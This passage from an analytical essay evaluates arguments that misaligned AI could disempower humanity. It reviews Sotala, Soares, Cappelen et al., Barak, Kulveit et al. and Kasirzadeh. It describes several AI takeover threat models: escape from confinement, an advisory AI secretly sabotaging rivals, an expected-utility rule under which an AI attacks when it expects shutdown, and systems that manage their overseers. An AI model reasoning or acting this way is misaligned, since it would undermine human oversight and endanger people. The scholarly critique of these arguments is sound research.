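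This suggests how catastrophic underweighting could arise in a system that nobody would call monstrous. Developers might teach it to care about people's welfare but do less well at teaching it to care who decides. GPT-4o's refusal isn't evidence against this, because it cited the harm the tumours would cause. A system that gently managed its overseers could sincerely have given the same answer.

Clark also needs strong assumptions, namely that the system treats its goal as settled and sees no value in letting people correct its mistakes. A system that was unsure of its goal could prefer to defer to people. Clark accepts that nobody knows how many systems will treat their goals as settled, and that an argument that gives the direction of an incentive but not its size isn't a prediction. He has found a less outlandish fault that would be strong enough for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but he doesn't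 show that many systems would have it or act on it.

### What the replies would do to the widened argument

If one of these replies succeeds, systems with fairly ordinary faults would try to take control because control is so useful. Misalignment in general would then lead to disempowerment, but only through systems that seek power over people. The argument would therefore need the power-seeking premise, and would differ from the narrow argument only in starting from a broader premise. If Amodei's version has to rely on the argument about incentives that he rejected, it can't be any more robust than that argument, and every doubt about coherent goals, time horizons and easy takeovers applies to it as well.

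If the replies fail, the widened argument needs another reason to think misalignment would be strong enough to lead to human disempowerment. Amodei's murderous systems are misaligned strongly enough, since a model bent on extermination underweights the harm of disempowerment about as severely as any model could. But they are only a small part of misalignment in general.

The scale of the harm might also come from something other than a system's values. People could hand over so much to AI that mild faults had enormous effects, or many systems could fail together. A system that slightly overvalued green tea could then contribute to a catastrophe without preferring that outcome to human control. Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to these arguments, because they make no claim about how strongly any system values power.

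## The case that many routes make the argument stronger

People who defend the widened argument often say that it doesn't depend on any one route to disaster. The narrow argument is conjunctive, so its conclusion needs every premise. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises, and a critic can defeat his argument by refuting any one of them. Defenders present the widened argument as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough for the conclusion, so a critic has to deal with all of them.

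### Sotala's alternatives to the classic takeover

In 2018 Kaj Sotala published a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, about the many ways an AI could become capable of causing a catastrophe. Until then, most discussion had followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics replied that the story would fail if any of its key premises were false, and took this as a reason to dismiss the whole danger. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of the chapter, Sotala agrees that such stories contain too many details. He responds by looking for alternative scenarios, any one of which could end badly.

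The classic story ends with an AI gaining what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. Sotala thinks a catastrophe requires less, since an AI could destroy humanity and perish in the attack without ever dominating the world. He therefore adds the concept of a major strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe, defined as serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

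An AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to get that far. It might be good at only one or two crucial things, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, if it was good enough to beat existing defences. In the chapter, published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), Sotala points out that the Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox a year, and that American and Russian nuclear weapons could probably kill most of humanity already. He thinks the world has avoided such disasters because of the values of the people in charge, not because causing one would take superhuman ability.

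This lowers what the step requires, but only partly. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, yet humanity kept control of its future. Sotala connects catastrophe to existential risk through what he calls global turbulence. Widespread destruction would weaken institutions and make it harder to coordinate and plan, and another AI project might then go out of control and do even more damage. That could happen, but a disaster plainly caused by AI might also persuade governments to impose controls that would prevent the next one.

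An AI with a major advantage might seem to have good reason to wait for a decisive one. Sotala borrows a rule from Carl Shulman to show why it might not. A rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

where P is the chance it gives the attack of succeeding and U is the value it places on each outcome. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It will attack only if it thinks it has a better than 60% chance. But if it expects its developers to shut it down soon, or a rival AI to take over first, cooperation might be worth only 5 to it, and any chance above 5% would do. (A system that cared about living people would put a low value on a victory that killed many of them, so this rule doesn't answer Thorstad's point about values.)

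Sotala combines the alternatives into four example scenarios:

| Scenario | Advantage | Where the capability comes from | How the AI gets its freedom | How many AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | An intelligence explosion, in which the AI repeatedly improves itself | It escapes | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | A gradual shift in power | People release it for economic reasons | Many |
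| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Crucial capabilities | They escape | Many |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | Crucial capabilities | It stays confined but is effectively in control | One |

In the last of these, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI that makes the company ever more powerful and quietly sabotages other people's AI projects. An AI that officially only gives advice could come to run a company if it had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by disagreeing. People might also free an AI because they trusted it, because they thought it wrong to keep it confined, or because they were desperate. One route can also make another easier. Sotala (2016) noted in an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, that an AI that gained power gradually might later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

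All this is a good answer to a critic who thinks the danger depends on an intelligence explosion. It's a weaker answer to Thorstad. Sotala divides the usual argument into a capability claim, that an AI could become able to do great harm, and a value claim, that it might act on values that conflict with humanity's. The chapter covers only the first of these in full, and he also leaves out harm that a cooperative AI causes by accident. The argument therefore has this form:

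(route 1 or route 2 or route 3 …) and the value claim

Adding routes makes it more likely that some AI could cause a catastrophe. But the argument still depends on both this and the value claim being true, and the probability that both are true can't be higher than the probability of the value claim alone.

### Soares's list of what must go right

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, applies disjunctive reasoning to nearly everything people would have to do to survive. His post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) responds to people who thought he was predicting a very specific disaster. He thinks survival is the specific outcome and that most other futures end in ruin. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, counting only misalignment and not misuse.

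His list of things that must go right falls into three groups. First, the state of the world has to allow a rescue. There must be a way to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) that prevents the world from being destroyed, a leading organisation must know of it and accept it, and that organisation must have time to build an aligned system without government interference. Second, alignment research has to succeed, which requires researchers to foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it, mostly without an actual AGI to study. Third, the organisation has to work well internally. It must distinguish real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and avoid splitting up or leaking its technology.

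One of De Morgan's laws, a basic rule of logic, connects this list to the disjunctive argument:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

If survival needs A, B and C, then it fails when any one of them is missing. A long list of requirements for survival is therefore also a long list of routes to ruin. But this only restates the claim that survival needs every item on the list, and someone still has to show that it does.

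Some of the items come close. If researchers overlook a lethal problem and nothing else would stop it, the result is ruin, but calling the problem "lethal" already assumes that result. Other failures only remove a safeguard. Soares wants teams to keep their insights secret because a larger lead might give them three years to work on alignment instead of six months. A leak would leave them less time, but they might still succeed in six months, or the problem might be easier than he expects. Missing a warning sign is fatal only if there was a real danger and nobody else noticed it.

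Soares concedes much of this, saying that some items trade off against each other, so a good enough technical solution might remove the need for global coordination or a well-run team. This weakens his case. If either a technical solution or coordination would be enough to save humanity, then by De Morgan's law ruin requires both to fail, and this part of the argument is conjunctive again.

He also raises the objection that he seems to be estimating the chance of survival in a way he has warned others against, by multiplying the probabilities of many separate stages to get a very low number. He agrees that the items are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their probabilities. His evidence that humanity isn't very competent includes the American government's response to COVID-19, when it banned private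 testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He doubts that an early AI disaster would make people act more sensibly, since the pandemic didn't.

Soares says that no number of further problems can push his estimate of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. He names being wrong about this as the one thing that could defeat his whole argument. Someone who accepts his low opinion of institutions therefore barely needs the list, while rejecting that opinion gives a reader reason to doubt most of the items at once. He may be right about institutions, but the many routes to ruin do little to support that single premise.

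A commenter called titotal noticed another gap. Soares never states as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, though he treats it as nearly certain. Titotal added that AI systems might do things people don't want without causing human extinction. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor and easy to surpass. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook about 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after some 72 hours of playing against itself. This example supports the view that AI systems will be much better than people at science and mathematics. It is a weaker answer to titotal's other point, because an AI has to have a reason to defeat humanity as well as the ability.

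### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, also begin with survival, but give it the opposite structure. They start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the three philosophers describe two ways each could be false. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to be a threat. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In an alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In an oversight story, some systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

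They think each story faces serious difficulties. Technical progress would have to stay stalled despite enormous investment, and even AI at a roughly human level might be dangerous if millions of copies ran the economy and the weapons. A ban would require countries to cooperate even though each had an incentive to cheat. Alignment would have to succeed despite competition over resources and over who is in control. Harmless indifference would provide only temporary safety, because if a powerful AI flew off into space, companies would go back to work on one that was more useful to them.

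Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and oversight would have to work throughout it. If the risk of a fatal failure is 0.1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is about 63%. They also expect new capabilities to get ahead of safety techniques occasionally, even if safety is usually ahead.

They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but humanity is destroyed only if the danger passes through all four. To estimate the risk, they take the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four numbers. They give several imaginary people's estimates of how likely each layer is to work:

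| Layer | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each layer as the pessimist, and gets a risk 6,561 times smaller. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures as unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance has to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5%.

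Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right, while in the four-layer account the success of any one layer is enough. The two accounts can still be compatible, since most of Soares's list is about what alignment needs to succeed. Alignment is only one of the layers, so there could be many ways for it to fail and still be three other layers.

### The step inside the second premise

The second premise is the step, stated without mentioning misalignment. Cappelen and colleagues say they don't analyse how AI would destroy humanity, whether by weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment. Because they define "extremely powerful" systems as ones with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, the remaining question is whether such systems would use those capabilities, and the answer has to come from the numbers for alignment and oversight.

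They count a system as aligned if it has no wish to destroy humanity, even as a means to something else, so one that cared only about obscure mathematics could pass. By the usual definition that system is misaligned, since nobody intended it to have that goal. The layer fails only if a system's goals are bad enough to make it want humanity gone. The moderate optimist's 50% is the chance of this extreme failure, and the chance that developers make systems with faulty goals could be much higher. Most of what Thorstad asks someone to show is that a system's goals would be this bad.

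In the commentary *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc (2025) argues that conflict doesn't entail destruction. Countries pursue long-term goals that favour some people over others and come into serious conflict, but nobody would take that alone as a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. We would want a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Svarc also thinks the evidence Cappelen and colleagues cite is too mild. One example from the research they cite on goal misgeneralisation is a model that asks a needless question before doing a sum.

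Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to critics that countries keep the peace partly by deterring one another, which only works if they are roughly equal in strength. Humans might have no way to deter a superintelligence. That is a good reason to think a conflict would go badly for humans, but it doesn't show that the AI would want to destroy them. For that, they rely partly on power-seeking. They suggest that AI systems might live in hostile conditions, with people constantly replacing them, taking the product of their labour and frustrating their goals, and that a desire for power or self-preservation would then be more dangerous. They need this only to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. Even so, an argument that relies partly on power-seeking can't be wholly independent of the narrow argument.

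There may also be more ways to survive. In another commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung describes a world with many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He compares this to humans, who have not yet caused an existential catastrophe because no individual is capable of it and large groups who wanted it would struggle to coordinate. The three authors accept this as a fifth survival story and agree that leaving out a story makes their estimate too high, though they doubt it is much too high. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%.

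In another respect, their figures are too low as estimates of disempowerment. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Humanity would be disempowered if that arrangement were permanent, but their table would classify the outcome as survival.

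### Barak's families of failure

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, casts a wider net. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have caused it. He describes five families of scenarios, which can overlap:

- people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon
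- misaligned AI disempowers people or harms them on a massive scale
- a few people gain control of a democratic country
- authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine

He is optimistic overall, but he thinks that if things go badly, the hot mess is the most likely explanation. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, data centre construction slows, and companies save their scarce computing power for their richest clients. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side, believing it has a temporary lead, strikes first.

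Misalignment is one of many causes of the war in Barak's sketch, and a small one. Rumours about the secret models spread partly because one or two of them have acted in the outside world without permission. A fairly ordinary fault thus contributes to a war that no AI aimed to start, which is the kind of link the widened argument needs. But the sketch stops at the first strike, before anyone has lost control of the future for good.

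Barak also describes how misalignment could grow. He thinks current models have what he calls bounded misalignment: when they fail, they do something related to the task, such as following the letter of an instruction and ignoring its purpose, and don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. One model can therefore monitor another with little risk that the two will collude. But he warns that even bounded misalignment could do great harm in high-stakes work, including the development of AI itself. If AI systems continually improve their successors, he expects misalignment to grow or shrink, because he finds it hard to believe that it would stay exactly the same. He thinks developers can make it shrink with enough effort. If it grows instead, it might still level off at something tolerable, since growth now doesn't imply growth without limit.

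He considers the scenarios together partly because a remedy for one can make another worse. Governments could make misuse harder by restricting the best models to a few trusted organisations, but that would concentrate power. Wider access would spread power but make misuse easier. Pausing AI development could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also entrench the leading companies. Cappelen and colleagues give a more extreme hypothetical example, in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels the need for a ban, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

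A critic who proposes a remedy for one route has to check how it would affect the others. This helps the disjunctive argument, but it also limits how far a defender can add the dangers together. The policies that make a small elite all-powerful tend to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so the two risks are unlikely to both be at their worst. Some measures also help against nearly all the risks, and Barak lists better alignment research and stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks.

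### What makes the argument robust

An argument that offers several routes to its conclusion is robust when refuting one route does not refute the others, so each route needs its own support. If ten routes share a doubtful premise, a critic can refute them all by refuting that premise. Two related threat models, one by the philosopher Adam Bales and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, may be an example of separate support. Bales (2025) notes that the two differ in their framing and draw on different evidence, and he thinks this makes the case for the whole family of such models more robust.

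Sotala's routes partly meet this standard. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible can still worry that companies will hand control to AI because it's profitable, since the evidence for that worry comes from economics. Cappelen and colleagues say the challenges to their survival stories are structurally independent, but they grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. A strategic conflict between AI systems and humans, for instance, would make both harder.

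Amodei's examples, such as the model that thinks it's playing a video game, all require an unwanted trait to become coherent and persistent. A critic could reject any one example without weakening the others, but a good reason to doubt that unwanted traits develop this way would count against all of them.

Barak's families have the most varied support, but some of them don't start from misalignment. A dictator whose AI systems obey every order is a danger even if alignment is solved. That is a reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't support the claim that misaligned systems would disempower humanity. The routes that would support it most are those in which ordinary faults lead to a permanent loss of control without any system having to seek power.

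## Whether routes without power-seeking end in disempowerment

Writers on AI risk have described four possible routes to disempowerment that don't rely on the power-seeking premise. A single system might set out to cause destruction, people might gradually hand over their influence, small disruptions might accumulate until society collapsed, or competition might favour whichever systems gathered the most power. An argument for any of these routes has to show why people would be harmed, why the harm would grow so large, why nobody would correct it, and why the faults of many systems would add up. Misalignment also has to contribute to the outcome, or the route won't support an argument from misalignment.

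### What people could lose

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that could happen to people if AI systems gained power:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. (A good basketball coach has power over the players too, but with their consent and for their benefit.)
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives, because they can't get food and shelter, for instance, or form relationships.
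- Disenfranchisement: humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales mostly sets aside how bad each of these would be, but some are closer to an existential catastrophe than others. Domination could leave people alive, fairly comfortable and able to break free later. It might also end by itself as systems become more capable. Bales thinks systems would have most reason to control people when the systems are moderately capable, since weaker ones couldn't manage it and much stronger ones would have little use for human labour and little to fear from resistance. Incapacitation would be catastrophic if it were worldwide and permanent, but it can also be local, as when a famine incapacitates people in one country.

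Permanent disenfranchisement is disempowerment in the full sense, since humanity would have lost control of its future for good. It also makes extinction more likely, because humans now make many of the important decisions and care whether humanity survives. Yet even permanent disenfranchisement might not destroy most of humanity's potential. Bales imagines humans running a flourishing Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would have a say in almost nothing that happened. Bales leaves open whether this would be a catastrophe, which would depend partly on what the AI systems built.

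*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. Neither depending on AI nor temporarily handing over decisions meets this standard.

AI systems could also gain a great deal of power without anybody losing any. Bales points out that illegitimate power over people always comes at their expense, but the power to do things need not. A researcher who cures cancer may get rich and still leave everyone else better able to live as they like. Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, so it doesn't directly imply that people would be worse off. That conclusion requires showing that AI systems would take resources people need, or would find it useful to control people.

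### A destructive system that does not want power

Amodei describes a model that decides humans deserve extermination. Its goal would be to harm people rather than rule them. It could do this without power over people, for example by releasing a pathogen, which doesn't require its victims to obey. But it would still need some combination of weapons, laboratories and money, which are also forms of power.

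An AI system that aimed at mass killing might acquire what it needed by itself. It would then be seeking power as a means, so the argument would still rely on a form of instrumental convergence. This form is less controversial than the usual one, because hardly anyone would deny that a would-be mass killer has a reason to get weapons. Alternatively, people might already have given the system what it needed by putting it in charge of a laboratory or a missile force. Then it wouldn't have to seek power, and the danger would depend on how much destructive capability people were willing to put under one system's control.

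An AI with what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage may be able to kill a great many people but not everyone, which is much harder. An attack that killed 99% of 8 billion people would leave 80 million survivors, many of whom would want to switch off the system that attacked them. To kill them too, the system would have to find them, protect its own computers and electricity supply, and keep attacking, perhaps for years. This would take territory, machines and information. A system that hadn't gathered any of these might well stop working when the power stations did, and the survivors could then rebuild.

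AI systems could therefore cause extinction without gathering more power only through a single attack that needed no follow-up. A disease that infected everyone before anyone fell ill might be enough. But whether such a disease is possible depends on biology, so evidence that AI systems have strange motives doesn't help to settle it.

A system could also kill people as a side effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without hating ants. Bales expects this kind of harm mainly from systems with open-ended goals, because modest goals take few resources. But systems with open-ended goals would be dangerous because they kept acquiring resources, so power-seeking re-enters this argument even earlier than it re-enters the argument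 about deliberate killing.

This route requires misalignment, since nobody intended the system to kill. A single system might be enough, without the faults of many adding up. But the result is probably terrible damage and a slow recovery rather than disempowerment, unless the system gathers power or people have given it an extraordinary amount.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route on which no AI system has to attack anyone. It extends the term "alignment" from AI to economies, cultures and states, which are aligned to the extent that they give people what they want. People keep them aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. But economies, cultures and states also depend on human work and thought, so they stop working properly if they fail people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues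 think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies get rich by supplying it. If AI systems did the work instead, people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. A firm that kept humans in charge of every important decision would lose out to rivals that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI more likely to take them. The early signs could be encouraging, because in one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion.

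They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or state payments, but almost all economic activity comes to serve ends other than theirs. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford even necessities, because AI systems can use land and energy more profitably. Relative disempowerment could still be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever, since people would have lost the ability to direct resources towards anything they valued.

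Culture depends on people in a similar way. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and read much of what circulated, they could keep such an ideology alive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite a small early example, Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations with Sydney went viral and became part of the training data for later models, and some models from other companies took on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

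Some evidence also suggests that people already let AI make decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users treating the assistant as an authority and apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, though it is unclear why. However, these findings concern individuals' control over their own beliefs and choices, and people can give up some of that control to a chatbot without losing their right to vote.

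States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the people they come from risks a coup. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or other outside income and can more easily ignore their citizens. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used AI to keep order would be in a similar position, and it might also predict protests and stop them before they began.

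People may not be able to rely on the state to correct the economy, or on culture to correct the state. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend for their living on a state that no longer needs their taxes and so has less reason to care about them. Harmful influence can also spread from one system to another, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. And the same incentives to replace people would affect all three systems at once, so they might well deteriorate together.

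This route answers the four questions more fully than any other. People come to harm because institutions no longer need them, and the harm is large because it affects whole societies. Correction fails because the means of correction weaken too, and the effects add up because similar incentives operate everywhere.

But none of this requires a misaligned AI system. Kulveit and colleagues say that the drift could happen even if every system followed its instructions, and that aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough to stop it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz also treats this as the default outcome even if developers align AI with its users. The system Clark describes, which manages its overseers for the sake of human welfare, could disempower people without any competition between systems. If they are right, gradual disempowerment would remain a serious danger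 even if the alignment problem were solved, so it would be a poor argument for fearing misalignment in particular.

### Would anyone keep power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, accepts that competition could take power from most people but doubts that it would take power from everyone unless AI was misaligned. It argues that if human labour earned nothing, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI systems could invest the money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. As long as people had most of the money, they would decide which cultural products sold.

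Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that owning capital doesn't protect anyone's power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, although they were rich when it began. But the entrepreneurs owned their businesses. For humanity to lose power as the aristocrats did, AI systems would have to own property, or control human property without serving its owners. One of the paper's authors, answering a similar objection online, expected assumptions about AI rights to be the first to break down. If AI systems don't gain such rights, it is hard to see how all the owners could lose out unless the systems managing their money were misaligned.

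The critic has even more trouble seeing how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies could lose control. There would be only dozens of them, so they could negotiate. If alignment had been solved, they would also have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them. The critic can still imagine everyone losing power, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

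Such a concentration of power wouldn't disenfranchise humanity by Bales's definition. He counts humanity as disenfranchised only if no human process plays a central role in shaping civilisation, and he counts the whims of a single dictator as a human process. A world that belonged to a few dozen people could be dreadful for everyone else, and it could last forever. But it would be a different catastrophe from the one the widened argument predicts, because some humans would still control the future.

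Another objection is that a peaceful loss of influence might not be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett also used the aristocracy as an example, but argued that its members lost influence as a class without necessarily becoming worse off as individuals, and that many other people gained. AI systems could similarly come to run most of civilisation while trading peacefully with humans, and their own interests might matter morally as well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to an aligned and wiser AI could give them more control over what happens to them.

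If Barnett is right, people could be disempowered without suffering an existential catastrophe. His argument requires people to have something to trade once their labour is worthless, most obviously property, since retirees can live well on their savings. But property depends on the laws that protect it, and in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems would enforce those laws on behalf of a state that no longer needed its citizens. The aristocrats, by contrast, lost their influence to other humans, who needed food and feared violence just as they did.

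### Would people let it happen?

A slow process should also be easier to correct than a sudden one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that once the problem had begun, people would understand it much better, could use powerful AI to help solve it, and would have an enormous incentive to do so if everyone was losing out. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection from sociology, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition that new technologies provoke. People act on what they believe is coming, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. They might therefore organise against AI long before it had made them powerless.

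This isn't entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do expect people to resist. Their example of the government that pays everyone an income is meant to show how this could backfire, but it doesn't show that resistance would backfire. They don't compare the strength of the pressure to replace people with that of the opposition it would provoke, so it's hard to say which would win. Jedlička himself thinks the mere expectation of extremely advanced AI could disrupt society, possibly through major conflict, before the technology arrived.

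Misalignment could make a route without power-seeking end in disempowerment. Bales notes that many systems with modest goals might together deprive people of what they need, as a plague of locusts can strip an area of vegetation, though he leaves the details for other work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops a similar scenario as the best case for the opposing view, and reports that it was more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 companies build the leading models, and hundreds of others adapt them for particular markets. The models don't seek power, but they are profitable to use even though they are not fully truthful and sometimes pursue preferences of their own.

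People then adopt beliefs that make them comfortable with what they are doing. They say, for example, that it isn't their place to judge an AI that wants to spend resources on paperclips. Most customers prefer systems that play down the danger, so companies supply those systems. People who object use AI less, start fewer AI companies and end up with a shrinking share of the economy. Each year, more of the world's resources go to activities that no human values, and too few people care enough to stop it.

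This scenario is very nearly what the widened argument needs, because the faults are ordinary and no system tries to take over, yet people still lose control of the future. Its weak point is that the faults have to last. The critic doubts that misalignment would stay at this middling level while companies had millions of highly capable systems working on alignment for years. If the systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation could help to align the next one better. If they were misaligned badly enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking. If they neither helped nor sabotaged the work, people would probably notice that the research was making no progress, though they might carry on anyway, since in this scenario many of them would rather not know.

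### Disruptions that accumulate

A society can also lose control of its future by collapsing. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts sudden catastrophes caused by a superintelligence with what she calls accumulative risk. On this view, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

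Whether the damage from disruptions accumulates depends on how quickly society recovers between them. Suppose society's resilience starts at 100, each disruption lowers it by 10 points, and it regains 8 before the next. After 40 disruptions and recoveries, resilience will be down to 20, and a shock that society would once have survived might destroy it. But if society regains all 10 points each time, its resilience will be back to 100 even after 400 disruptions and recoveries.

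Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust one another or their governments enough to organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

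Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one place can spread worldwide. This is a good explanation of how the damage could spread, but a much weaker one of why it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. A worldwide collapse might be harder to recover from than earlier ones because no intact neighbour would be left to help. But the survivors wouldn't face an AI system trying to stop them from rebuilding, and Kasirzadeh doesn't identify anything else that would prevent them from doing so over the following centuries.

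Jedlička's complaint about missing opposition also applies to her own argument, though she allows for temporary recoveries and lists the limits of corrective feedback among the open questions. She doesn't show that the losses would outpace the recoveries.

Misalignment plays only a small part in her scenario. Criminals use AI to break into household devices, governments use it for surveillance, and companies use it to replace workers. In most of these cases the AI does what its users want. Faults matter when one system builds on another's mistakes, when trading systems react to each other and destabilise markets, and when minor errors in healthcare and communications become serious during the blackout. These faults add up because each failure further strains everything connected to it. But the scenario would still include the unemployment, propaganda, cyberattack and wars without them.

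### Selection for power

The last route relies on competition. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their interests and helps expand their influence. They add that those that do not prioritize gathering power will probably lose influence to those that do, which could threaten catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. "Those" could mean either the states or the AI systems. This matters because some humans remain in charge if an ambitious state wins the competition, but they might not if an ambitious AI system wins.

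Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier work on both possibilities. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that evolutionary pressures would favour selfish AI systems. Research on competition between states concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". For selection to work on AI systems, they would have to differ from one another, pass on their traits and spread at different rates because of those traits. To some extent they already do, since companies try many versions of a model, build new ones partly from the output of old ones, and drop the versions that fail.

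But selection doesn't have to favour systems that gather power. Companies and customers do most of the choosing at present, and they have reasons to choose systems that do as they are told. Farmers have similarly bred cattle to be docile over thousands of years. Systems that gather power would have the advantage only if they were competing for resources largely outside human control, or if people wanted systems to gather power for them.

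In an online exchange about gradual disempowerment, a defender of the idea imagined two teams of humans and AI systems competing for survival. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B makes the same request but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender expected Team A to survive, but with its humans no longer in power. A sceptic replied that if alignment had been solved, the condition would put Team B at almost no disadvantage, because its AI could gather power just as aggressively as Team A's and still let the humans decide what to do with it.

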